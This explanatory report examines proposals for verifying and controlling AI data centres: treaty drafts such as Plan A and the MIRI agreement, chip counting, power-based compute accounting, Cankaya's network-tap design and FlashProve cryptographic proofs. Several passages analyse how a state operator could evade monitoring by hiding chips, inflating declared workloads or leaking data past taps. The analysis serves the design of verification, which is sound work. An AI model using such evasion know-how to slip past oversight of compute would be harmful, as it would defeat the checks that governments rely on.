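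The government had published no criteria for either decision. Anthropic said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position, which made it hard to know what evidence would settle the matter. In his statement, Lutnick named no test that the models had passed. Without a published standard, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic fixed a real danger, persuaded officials that there had never been one, or benefited from a change in political mood. Rival developers cannot learn from the case how to avoid a suspension.

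Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted the case for extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. OpenAI had delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited access to a small group of vetted partners. Customers in allied countries had the most to complain about, because the order excluded them by nationality, the first exemptions went only to American organisations, and their governments had no formal way to appeal.

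## What international arrangements have been proposed for AI computing facilities?

The two most detailed proposals would have the United States and China check each other's AI data centres, but they differ over who may shut down the chips. Under the draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a technical body orders chips to be shut down when it can no longer verify their use, though either country can veto the order. Under Plan A, which a group of AI forecasters published in July 2026, each country would eventually be able to halt the other's chips at any time without proving a violation. Less detailed proposals would put the most powerful computers in shared sites, or stop selling chips to countries that regulate AI badly.

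### What the draft agreement limits

Scher and colleagues want to delay superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which they think could take decades. Their draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and cap further training of models that existed before the agreement at 10²³ FLOP. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone can download many of these models, so governments could not stop people from running them, but they could limit how much people change them.

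A "covered chip cluster" is any group of AI chips with more computing capacity than sixteen H100s. Chips count together if they are in the same place, are linked by fast connections, or work on the same task, so a company could not escape the rule by spreading eighty linked chips over ten offices. Every such cluster would have to be in a declared and monitored site. Smaller groups could stay outside these sites, because they would be too slow to reach the banned level of training in a practical time.

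Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters, list them and gather them into declared sites. The list would give each chip's location, type and serial number where available, and governments would update it at least every 90 days. Anyone moving chips would need to give 14 days' notice and get approval. Broken chips would count as working until the technical body certified their destruction, so that owners could not report good chips as scrap and hide them. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a bigger site and use it remotely.

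Scher and colleagues also consider having governments declare their largest sites first. Governments might have ten days to declare sites with more than 100,000 chips and another thirty to declare those with more than 10,000. This order would suit intelligence agencies, which can find the big sites first, but it would give a dishonest government more time to hide the small ones.

The draft applies a version of conditional use to chip factories. If inspectors cannot track a factory's output, the factory must stop making AI chips until the technical body accepts its monitoring. The two leading governments could also cap the world's yearly production of AI chips, so that no country could build up a large stock and then leave the agreement.

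Limits on chips would lose their effect as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If that continued,

computation needed after n years = computation needed now ÷ 3ⁿ

In a little over four years, more efficient training would let 10²² FLOP achieve what 10²⁴ achieves now, and sixteen H100s can perform 10²² FLOP in about a week. The draft by Scher and colleagues therefore also bans or controls research into more efficient training and better AI chips. Popper did not address the comparable case of a state finding a substitute for steel.

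The draft's restrictions on research extend well beyond computing facilities. Governments would have to interview researchers and keep track of where they worked, much as the American consultants of 1946 had expected to do with atomic scientists. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, which makes the task conceivable. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that without such restrictions governments would eventually have to monitor home computers.

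### Who could stop the chips under the draft

An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Its members would have to agree on every proactive decision, and each could veto decisions by the technical body that runs the monitoring.

Either country can prevent a medium-sized training run by withholding approval, because the run cannot start until both American and Chinese inspectors approve it. At a site already running models, a veto can instead keep the chips on. If inspectors found broken seals there and the technical body ordered the chips turned off, a host state that was one of the two Council members could veto the order, because the draft makes no exception for a member's own data centres.

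The draft could avoid this by making a stop the default, as the Security Council did with the return of sanctions on Iran. A doubtful site could keep running only if the United States and China both agreed. Either country could then stop the other's chips by refusing, which would protect against cheating but also make it easy to hurt a competitor.

Under the draft, any member could request a challenge inspection, but the United States and China would both have to approve it, so either could block a search of its own territory. Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention are much harder to block. Once the draft's Council had approved a search, the host would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. The draft's article on these inspections does not require the site to stop running its chips while the inspectors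 wait.

If the Council found a violation, it could demand closer monitoring, make the offender give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes. A finding against the United States or China would apparently need the accused country's vote.

But a member could take Protective Actions without waiting for the Council. It would need credible evidence that someone was building superintelligence or about to try, and except in emergencies it would first have to try measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It would also have to say publicly what would make it stop. The Council would review the action and could respond if it judged the force unnecessary or excessive. The draft makes it procedurally easier for one of the two leading powers to bomb a data centre in the other than to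 have inspectors sent there.

Chips shut down because nobody could verify their use would be turned back on once the technical body accepted the monitoring. A training run that had broken the limits could resume only with the body's approval. A country that wanted to leave the agreement would have to give a year's notice and surrender or destroy its large chip clusters before leaving. Scher and colleagues concede that this would be hard to enforce, citing North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They mention stronger safeguards that they left out, including data centres in third countries and switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's chips.

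### Plan A and its mutual off switches

Plan A uses both of those safeguards. It comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group, led by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but is not a co-author, describes the plan's chip rules in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* on Astral Codex Ten.

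Chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspection. Customers would need permission to resell chips, and data centres would have to show that they could resist cyber-attacks. Data centres that train AI would also publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and someone would have to be able to prove that they were running the code they had declared. Alexander compares this to American controls on medicines such as Xanax, under which factories and pharmacies register and admit inspectors. The comparison fits registration and inspection, but it does not cover a foreign rival's ability to switch off a data centre.

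Plan A would exempt phones and laptops. It estimates that training one leading model would require linking 5 to 10 per cent of all the world's phones and computers. If production of consumer devices seemed likely to double from its current level, governments might limit it or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they could not train AI.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two countries would trace existing chips through their power use and the manufacturers' sales records, then move them to licensed sites open to the other side's auditors. The designers expect to find 98.5 per cent of the chips. They assume that a cheating government would use the rest to build the most dangerous military AI it could, and calculate that the government would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

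Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of hidden chips, not on their share of the total. If a country with a million H100s hid 1.5 per cent of them, it would have 15,000 hidden chips. At the speed assumed for the draft agreement, these could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 19 hours. The country could therefore exceed the draft's central limit within a day while hiding no more chips than Plan A allows for.

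Plan A can tolerate more hidden computing because it is meant to achieve its purpose within a decade or two. The United States and China would set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they would pause at roughly the level of the most capable humans and use those systems to work out how to make more powerful ones safe. The plan depends on this research succeeding on time. Alexander fears that the agreement would collapse before a longer delay ended, and cites the Iran nuclear deal as an example of how soon such agreements can fail. Scher and colleagues would prepare for a halt of decades, which requires a much longer-lasting agreement, because nobody knows how hard the safety problem is.

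The plans also differ on research. After 2030, Plan A would forbid companies from training new models that anyone could download, but require them to publish the research behind their models. Any company with enough permitted computing could then build comparable models, which is meant to keep one firm or government from gaining overwhelming power. Scher and colleagues would ban much of that research, because publishing it would help people hiding chips.

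*AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes Plan A, under which each country would regulate its own companies while the others verified what they did. There would be no international regulator. Software in the chips would eventually let either the United States or China halt work in the data centres at any time. Until that software was ready, both countries would rely on cruder switches.

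*Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by the research group Forethought, describes an agreement between the United States and China. If it broke down, each country could destroy the computing capacity that the other had added since signing it. The United States might build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China might build its own in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's without bloodshed and with less risk of starting a world war. American chips would need regular encrypted "continue" messages from China. If China detected a breach, it would destroy the American sites.

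Destruction is central because a pause would leave both countries with many chips and with software techniques they had agreed not to use. A country that broke the agreement could adopt those techniques and gain a large advantage almost at once, and the other might have very little time to respond. A threat to destroy the data centres could deter this even if inspectors would be too slow to stop it.

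Under Plan A, then, a country could stop use on suspicion alone, and technically would not need even that. Each country is restrained by the other's ability to retaliate. This may work against an open attempt to win the race, but it is a poor way to deal with a broken seal or a disputed log. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, argues that it has no real decision procedures. Alexander's summaries do not describe an investigation that could return a halted site to use, so its owner might have to wait until the rival government let it run.

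Alexander calls the agreement "trustless", meaning that neither side could gain by cheating. Friedman disputes this in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, arguing that each country would still have to trust the other's first declaration of its chips, the monitoring equipment and the rules of evidence, and trust the other not to use inspections for spying. He adds that the project's own assessment lists core work on physical inspection as not started or not on track.

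### A data centre that both sides have checked

*Verification for International AI Governance*, published by Harack, Trager and colleagues in July 2025, examines which agreements about AI could be verified by states. Its scheme could support either a ban like Scher and colleagues' or a moving ceiling like Plan A's, because the paper does not draft a treaty of its own.

One proposed scheme is meant to let a government prove what its chips have computed without exposing military or commercial secrets. Governments would fit their own data centres with hardware built only for verification, and they would create a separate data centre, checked by both sides, to process sensitive evidence privately. The separate centre could, for instance, repeat a sample of the work that an operator had declared and report only whether the results matched. The United States and the Soviet Union had no such way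 to separate inspection from spying in 1946.

The owners would keep their data centres and still choose their own workloads. Only the checking would happen at a shared site, so they would concede less than if all powerful AI were put in a joint facility. But evidence of a violation would not by itself stop the chips, and states would still have to agree on who could stop them and on what grounds.

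Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, including that developers might spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency, that training methods might improve rapidly, and that armies and intelligence agencies might use AI for secret work that a treaty also had to cover. If the scheme works under those conditions, it should work under easier ones, but the five-year figure is a forecast about equipment that engineers have yet to build and install.

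The forecast matters because the draft agreement gives governments only 120 days to gather their chips. If reliable verification is years away, many sites might have to stay off from the start. Harack and colleagues would limit these shutdowns by developing the verification equipment before states need it.

According to one proposal, governments could already verify agreements to pool resources, because members of a joint institution normally see enough of its work to know that nobody is misusing their contributions. The proposal cites the European Coal and Steel Community as one precedent.

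### Shared sites and certified countries

*AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* also draws on the Coal and Steel Community. It proposes an international organisation that would bring most of the computing used for advanced AI into a few secure facilities. The organisation could halt dangerous work by restricting access to its computers and models. Member states would have their own off switches to use collectively, and in extreme cases a state could intervene alone. These powers are partly meant to keep the organisation from becoming tyrannical.

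*5 Plan A Scenarios* points out that putting all the computing facilities in one place would make them easy to monitor but would be politically difficult. Governments would have to agree on where to build the site and how to settle disputes, and whoever controlled the territory would hold something very valuable. The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants had sought protection by spreading atomic plants among countries. A single site would lose that protection unless its host were too weak to exploit it or outsiders could disable the chips remotely.

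Other proposals put pressure on countries instead of on individual sites. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes a new organisation to certify whole jurisdictions. It would judge whether each government's oversight of AI met international standards, while governments supervised their own companies. Member countries would refuse imports of goods made with AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also stop selling AI chips to those jurisdictions.

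A country would lose its certificate if its oversight was found inadequate, but not over suspicion about one data centre. Its existing chips would keep running, but its companies would lose customers and new supplies. This resembles the chemical weapons treaty's ban on trade with non-members, except that a country could lose trade for poor conduct as well as for not joining. Like the American Unverified List, it would also hurt careful companies for their government's failings.

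Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) takes its name from Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that led to the IAEA. It proposes that states that control the supply of chips regulate AI at home, share its benefits with other countries and keep chips away from states that would undermine these efforts. Unlike an export ban alone, the offer of benefits gives poorer countries a reason to take part. However, the suppliers' power would again depend on future deliveries.

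### Who should do the inspecting

Governments can inspect one another or have a new or existing organisation do it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues compared these choices in a database of 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. In treaties between two countries, the two countries inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. Treaties with more members used an organisation's inspectors 47.4 per cent of the time, about ten times the rate for two-country treaties.

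Numbers explain much of the difference. If every country wanted to check every other,

pairs of countries = n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

If fifty countries inspected each other in pairs, they would need 1,225 separate arrangements. An international organisation can do the inspections once for all of them, and a country suspected of a violation finds it harder to dismiss the results as a rival's propaganda.

Mutual inspection can still be very thorough. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Each government trusted its own inspectors and could punish obstruction by obstructing in return. Plan A relies on this balance, which suits the United States and China but leaves other countries dependent on what those two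 report. Those countries would join as observers with little say and in return get benefits such as data centres on their territory and access to advanced AI.

The draft agreement combines the two methods. Its technical body would collect information for the whole coalition, but the American and Chinese governments would also make their own assessments, using everything the body learned. A smaller country might therefore see the body as an inspectorate that mainly serves those two governments.

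Andersson Sundén and colleagues favour a new organisation modelled on the one that enforces the chemical weapons treaty, partly because of that body's experience with industry. It would also borrow from the nuclear test ban organisation, whose network of 337 facilities detects explosions. The new organisation would continuously monitor data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. In their database, organisations use remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as countries that inspect each other.

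Satellite surveillance and other intelligence gathering would need separate protection. Under the draft agreement, all members would promise not to interfere with each other's surveillance or hide activities from it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues' figures suggest this would be new, since every such clause in the database comes from a two-country treaty.

One proposal would not use the IAEA to inspect AI computing facilities. Using it would save time, since it already has seals, cameras and legal experience, but its inspectors know nuclear material, not AI training. A new organisation would also struggle to find staff, because inspectors at the nuclear and chemical agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Inspection procedures would need constant revision because AI changes substantially every 6 to 24 months.

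The Uppsala comparison, which came out of a two-day research event, shows which inspectors governments have accepted, but not which ones detected violations. Slightly more than half of the arrangements in larger treaties did not use an organisation's inspectors. The comparison supports creating a new body for an agreement with many members, but it gives the United States and China little reason to wait for that body before they start checking each other. Scher and colleagues outline a sequence in which the two countries test their methods together and other states join later.

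### The designs compared

Plan A would let a rival stop chips on suspicion. The draft agreement would stop them when verification failed, unless the United States or China used its veto. It would impose the Council's penalties only after a finding. The certification proposal would allow action only after a finding about a country's oversight.

| Design | What it covers | Who owns and who inspects | What it forbids | What stops use | What restores use |
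|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft agreement (Scher and colleagues) | Clusters above 16 H100s, chip factories, AI research | Present owners; technical body with American and Chinese inspectors | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP; research towards superintelligence | Failed verification, subject to veto; a run that breaks the limits | Technical body accepts the monitoring or approves the run |
| Plan A (AI Futures Project) | Chip factories, buyers and data centres | Present owners, with some new sites in third countries; the two powers audit each other | AI above a ceiling that rises over time; new downloadable models after 2030 | Either power's decision, without a finding | The rival lets the chips run; owners must replace destroyed ones |
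| Jointly verified data centre (Harack and colleagues) | Whatever computing an agreement regulates | Present owners, plus one site that both sides have checked | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement |
| Shared facilities (*AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence*) | Most computing for advanced AI | An international organisation holds it; the organisation and member states monitor | AI above agreed limits outside the shared system | The organisation restricts access, or states use off switches | The organisation or states lift the restriction |
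| Certification of jurisdictions (Trager and colleagues) | A country's whole system of AI oversight | Present owners; governments supervise companies and an organisation assesses governments | Oversight below international standards | Existing chips keep running; trade stops after a finding | The country regains its certificate |

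## What can inspectors establish at a data centre?

Using existing methods, inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, show with fair confidence that nobody had moved or opened them, and estimate roughly how much computing they had done. As of December 2026, inspectors could not yet reliably establish what the chips had been computing if a capable government wanted to hide it. Many of the rules that states might agree on depend on what the chips are computing, because the same chips can answer customers' questions and train a forbidden model on the same day.

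### Counting the chips

A count starts from the operator's own list of its chips. Inspectors compare the list with the racks, seal the racks, and put cameras on the doors. They also need custody records, which follow each chip from the factory to the site and eventually to the scrapyard:

chips that should be present = chips delivered − chips moved with approval − chips certified as destroyed

As in Iraq, this bookkeeping works best for large, numbered objects. Chips have numbers too, but they are small and people can relabel them, as the Texas smuggling case showed. Inspectors must therefore be able to open racks and read the numbers from the hardware itself. Somebody also has to watch the building between visits. Naci Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes continuously monitoring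 who enters a data centre and which devices they touch. Cankaya treats seals as a useful extra, but doubts that any seal alone will withstand a highly capable government in the near future.

Checking that a chip is the one inspectors saw last month needs less new technology than anything else they might check. An unbroken seal is good evidence that it is the same chip, but the chip may have been giving false reports since it left the factory. Cankaya points to researchers who sabotaged chips by changing only the traces of other elements that control how transistors behave. They added no circuits, and the change was nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope.

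### Measuring how much they computed

The number of chips at a site and their peak speed set an upper limit on how much computing it can do. Inspectors need measurements to find out how much it actually did. Busy chips draw more power than idle ones, and training a model across many chips usually produces heavy, regular traffic between them. Chips also record their own activity.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, describes how power meters and similar sensors could support "compute accounting". Inspectors would estimate the site's total computing from the sensors and compare it with what the declared work should have needed:

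unexplained computing = computing estimated from sensors − computing needed for the declared work

Meters can sit outside the machines, so inspectors don't have to see any data, and operators can add them to existing sites. The difficulty is accuracy. If, for illustration, the estimate for a site with 100,000 H100s could be wrong by 5 per cent, an operator could hide the work of 5,000 chips. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, those chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft treaty's limit on training runs, in a little over two days.

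An operator could also exaggerate how much computing its declared work requires. If a job needs 80 units and the operator claims it needs 100, the operator can use the other 20 for something else and the sensor readings will still match the claim. To catch this, inspectors must know how efficiently a given job could run on a given set of machines, which the RAND paper lists as an open research problem.

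The chips' own records would be more precise. Some recent chips, including the H100, offer "confidential computing", which protects data while the chip processes it and produces signed records of the software the chip is running. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, this can already support credible claims about low-sensitivity computations on a limited scale. But an inspectorate that relies on it must trust the chip, its manufacturer and the manufacturer's government, so China would be unlikely to accept records from Nvidia chips as evidence about an American data centre.

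Inspectors can also learn little from a total about what the computing was for. Cankaya argues that figures such as the overall amount of training, or the split between training and inference, are too coarse to expose secret AI development. They would still help enforce a simple ceiling like the one in the draft treaty, if the sensors were accurate enough.

### Identifying the workload

The Oxford initiative observes that an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn "essentially nothing" about its computations without special tools. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes a similar problem with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, although the two had identical first stages. Inspectors could at least measure a missile, but two racks of AI chips can be identical in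 every part while one runs a permitted model and the other trains a forbidden one.

One such tool is repeating some of the computation the operator has declared. The operator declares that certain chips ran a certain model on a certain request and produced a certain reply. Inspectors run the same model on the same request and see whether they get the same reply. For training, they can start from a saved copy of the partly trained model and repeat a few steps.

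In practice the results often differ slightly. AI chips round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Even a tiny difference can lead the model to choose another word, which may change everything after it. Cankaya thinks inspectors can reproduce a computation exactly if the operator records the type of chip, the model's exact weights (its internal numbers), how the work was divided among chips, the software versions, and how many requests the chips processed together. He has demonstrated this on a model with about four billion weights, which is small by current standards. Others accept small mismatches and use statistical tests to decide whether the claimed model plausibly produced the reply.

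Repetition also requires a copy of the model. A leading AI company's model weights are its most valuable secret, and a government may have secret uses for the same chips, so neither will give a copy to a rival's inspectors.

### An add-on system that keeps secrets on site

Cankaya's design would do the checking where the secrets are kept. It would work with existing chips, and neither government would have to trust a chip that the other had made or approved.

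The operator first divides its chips into groups and arranges the cables so that all data entering or leaving a group passes through a few monitored links. For inference, a group might contain a few hundred chips. At each link, a glass splitter sends a copy of the signal to a simple device called a network tap. The tap turns each batch of data into a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the data changes. Nobody can practically reconstruct the data from its hash.

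Only the fingerprints go to the foreign inspectorate. The operator receives a copy and recalculates each fingerprint to confirm that the tap is sending out nothing else. The operator keeps the underlying data, or a way to reproduce it, inside the building.

Later, the inspectorate picks some fingerprints at random, and the operator must supply the corresponding data to a sealed room at the site. If the data is missing or doesn't match its fingerprint, the operator fails the check. Because the inspectorate already held the fingerprints when it chose, the operator cannot rewrite the records after learning which ones were chosen.

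The room contains at least three computers: one that the operator trusts, one that the inspectorate trusts, and one from a third party. Each repeats the declared work and checks it against the agreed rules. A verdict leaves the room only if all three agree, and by default it contains almost nothing beyond the fingerprints that the inspectorate asked about. The heavy computation can run on fast, untrusted chips because they are never given the operator's claimed answer, so a sabotaged chip could not fake a match without doing the calculation.

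According to Cankaya, nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. His design avoids this problem by requiring both sides to trust only glass splitters, one-way links and similar components that contain no logic, which either side can examine in a laboratory.

The operator might still try to get data past the taps, for instance by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya proposes sensors, filters and jamming to counter this. He aims to keep leaks from the monitored chips too slow for hidden work to be practical, rather than to stop every leak. The sealed room needs much stricter protection, because it holds foreign equipment next to the operator's secrets and even a few leaked bits could matter.

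Training is harder to monitor this way than inference. A large training run may use the whole site, so either the monitored group must be very large or the taps must handle the very fast connections between chips. Cankaya calls the design his current best idea and asks experts to find its mistakes. Several parts do not exist yet, including a tamper-resistant device that removes hidden messages from network traffic. He also leaves open how to install and power the taps securely.

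### How many records to check

Inspectors could not repeat all of a large site's work without a second site of similar size. They can check a random sample instead. If a share *p* of the records is false and inspectors check *n* of them, then

chance of catching at least one false record = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose that 1 per cent of the records are false. A single check has a 99 per cent chance of landing on a true record and finding nothing. Two checks both miss with a probability of 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98 per cent. After 100 checks the chance that all of them have missed is down to 37 per cent, and after 300 it is 5 per cent. Cankaya gives the following results:

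| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 63% |
| 3,000 | almost certain | 95% |

The formula does not depend on the size of the site. Three hundred checks are as informative about a billion records as about a million, so the share of records that inspectors need to check falls as sites grow.

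At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, a site with 100,000 H100s performs about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day, so a run at the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would take up nearly 12 per cent of one day's computing. If the operator disguised the run as permitted work, and inspectors checked 30 records a day that each covered the same amount of computing, the inspectors would have about a 97 per cent chance of checking at least one false record. If the operator spread the run over 100 days, only about 0.12 per cent of the records would be false, but inspectors would make 3,000 checks in that time, and their chance would again be about 97 per cent.

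Spreading the run out would help the inspectors. They would probably catch a 100-day run by about the twentieth day. If the operator instead used every chip at once, the run would take less than three hours, and inspectors might not discover it until the model was finished and copied. Even very good sampling therefore cannot replace a means of stopping the chips quickly.

These figures assume that checking a false record always exposes it, and that the records cover everything the chips did. Work that never passed a tap leaves no record to sample, so inspectors would still need the power measurements and the chip count.

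Honest records will sometimes fail checks too. A failure may come from cheating, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, or a flaw in the checking software, and Cankaya stresses that inspectors can't tell which from the result alone. If one honest record in a thousand failed for technical reasons, 30 checks a day would produce a false alarm about once a month. Under conditional use, each false alarm could stop part of the site. Cankaya wants tests beforehand to learn what ordinary faults look like, and an agreed procedure for investigating failures that don't fit those patterns.

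### Cryptographic proof

A zero-knowledge proof could make the sealed room unnecessary, because it lets the operator convince others that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its secret inputs. The operator writes the calculation as a huge set of equations and commits to all the values in them. An error-correcting code then spreads the effect of any false value across the whole record, so that testing a few random places is almost certain to reveal it. The operator masks its answers so that the tests don't disclose the secret values.

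On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released a research prototype called FlashProve that does this for a large language model. The provider publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights and can then attach a proof to each reply. Anyone with the fingerprint, the request and the reply can check the proof on an ordinary processor. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), Anthropic suggests regulators could use such proofs to require companies to serve only approved models.

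Anthropic tested FlashProve on a compressed version of Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, a proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) is about 18.78 megabytes. Checking it takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one. To produce a proof, FlashProve needed about 72 times as long per chip as ordinary software took to process the same text, and about 94 times as long at the heaviest load tested.

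Ticong points out in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the comparison is with processing a prompt, which usually takes less time per token than writing a reply. FlashProve is still much faster than an earlier system, VerInf, which Infobae reports took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100, so 1,000 tokens take around nine seconds of GPU time.

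Operators could limit the extra computation by proving only a sample of requests. If an operator proved one request in 10,000, and each took 90 times the ordinary computing time, this would add less than 1 per cent to the time its chips spent processing prompts. Cankaya makes a similar calculation for an older and slower proof system. If 100 of a site's 200,000 chips produced proofs and no proof failed for a day, inspectors could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of requests broke the rules. His hypothetical site answers about 17 billion requests a day, so almost five million could still have broken the rules.

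FlashProve establishes less than its purpose suggests. By default, a proof confirms only one token, the one the model would rank highest after the preceding text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but against a looser standard. Solberg (2026), who presents a rival system in *Sable*, notes that FlashProve does not check the random choices chatbots normally make between likely words, and that a reply the provider has cut short passes as a complete one.

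The proof also applies to a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, while commercial services usually allow rounding. Anthropic's researchers looked at 192 replies from ordinary software, and Ticong reports that none matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position. An honest operator would therefore have to run the whole-number version for its customers, or accept a test loose enough to allow the differences. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid this by checking pieces of the ordinary computation against allowed rounding errors. But under its default settings, a provider could skip just under half the computation on every reply and still pass.

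FlashProve covers a model's replies, not its training. Even a perfect proof for every reply would not show what the chips did between replies or what other chips in the building were doing. Proofs about training are still limited to a much smaller scale. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) produces certificates about the outcome of training in under a minute, after a few minutes of preparation, but for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and with artificial test data. Inspectors cannot yet use cryptography to rule out a secret training run.

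### Why more assurance exposes more secrets

Mark Daley, chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, doubts that better tools will settle the matter. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) starts from the 1963 dispute over whether a nuclear test ban needed three inspections a year or seven. Inspections were useful because instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but no scientist had derived either number. Each number was a government's political judgment about how much doubt it could accept.

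Daley sees the same conflict in AI. To learn whether a training run stayed under a limit, a monitor might ask about the number of chips, their connections, their traffic and their workload. It would also learn how fast the inspected country could mobilise its computing, where the bottlenecks were, and which sites did military work. Fearing this, the inspected country restricts what it provides. That leaves more doubt, which opponents of the agreement at home use to demand more access, and the inspected country becomes more fearful. Better AI worsens this cycle because it can extract more from the same data, including data that a rival stored years earlier.

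The two newest proof systems illustrate his point on a small scale. Solberg's Sable proves more than FlashProve because it covers every token of a reply and the random choices between words. But its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights. He therefore recommends the current version only for models whose weights are already public, and he hopes to remove this limit by adding a zero-knowledge layer. Song identifies a subtler leak. If rounding sometimes prevents an honest provider from producing a proof, the failures reveal something about the hidden computation.

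Cankaya's sealed room and zero-knowledge proofs are both meant to provide assurance without exposing sensitive information. Daley accepts that, under stated assumptions, a zero-knowledge proof can limit what it reveals. He asks for monitoring that is "filterable", meaning that the inspected country can check for itself what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Cankaya's taps would meet part of that demand, because the operator sees everything they send. But Daley considers it unproven that filtering would work against a hostile state across a whole inspection system. He adds that a government cannot rely on a proof to determine how much remaining risk it should accept.

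The designs could protect secrets inside the computation, such as weights, code and customers' messages, which may be the secrets companies care about most. They do much less to hide physical facts. An inspectorate cannot verify a count of chips without learning roughly how many there are and where they are, and a power meter shows when a laboratory is busy. Cryptography therefore cannot address the Soviet Union's worry in 1946 that a list of its sites would serve as a list of targets. Satellites already reveal many large sites, so inspection may give away less about data centres than it would have about hidden atomic plants.

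### What was ready in December 2026

Counting and sealing could begin almost at once, although an inspectorate would need trained people and access to thousands of racks. Power meters are ordinary equipment, but nobody has shown that inspectors can use them to estimate a site's computing accurately enough to catch a determined cheat. According to the 2025 RAND paper, it will probably be possible to circumvent both chip-based monitoring and add-on devices until researchers make substantial progress, but whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start with little preparation. Their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal or frightened they are.

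The tools for checking workloads are still prototypes or designs. FlashProve's code repository describes it as an unmaintained research artefact, and Help Net Security reports that its developers do not promise that the paper, the formal proofs and the running code all match. Cankaya wants a system that operators could install within weeks or months, but engineers have not yet built its parts or tested them by attacking them. The field is small. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers on trustworthy evidence about AI systems. A separate workshop on verifying AI treaties drew about 40 people, and its report, Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, says that building the field is only beginning.

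Inspectors can confirm that a data centre is off far more easily than they can confirm that it is being used only as agreed. An idle site draws little power, and inspectors can unplug its network cables and seal its racks. If states agreed to a halt now, they could verify it long before they could verify proper use, which is the condition for ending the halt. Some sites might therefore have to stay closed for years, even if their operators were willing to show inspectors everything.

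States could shorten the wait by reopening sites for work that is easier to check. Openly published models have no secret weights, so inspectors could rerun samples of their computations without a zero-knowledge proof, though they would still have to protect users' messages. Inspectors could also require slow connections between groups of chips, which would make large training runs impractical, and could check the connections by examining the cables. Companies that run secret models on tightly connected chips would wait longest, including the leading developers whose agreement a halt would most need.

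## How can the use of a data centre be stopped and restored?

A government or an inspectorate can already stop a data centre by ordering the operator to shut down, cutting the power or removing essential parts. These methods only work while whoever controls the site cooperates, and a host state that seized it could undo most of them. Chips could instead require an operating licence, which is a signed digital permission that expires. If someone in another country had to renew it, the licence would still restrict the chips after a seizure. AI chips do not yet need such licences to run, and even if they did, the host state could keep computing until the last ones expired.

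### Stopping a site without changing its chips

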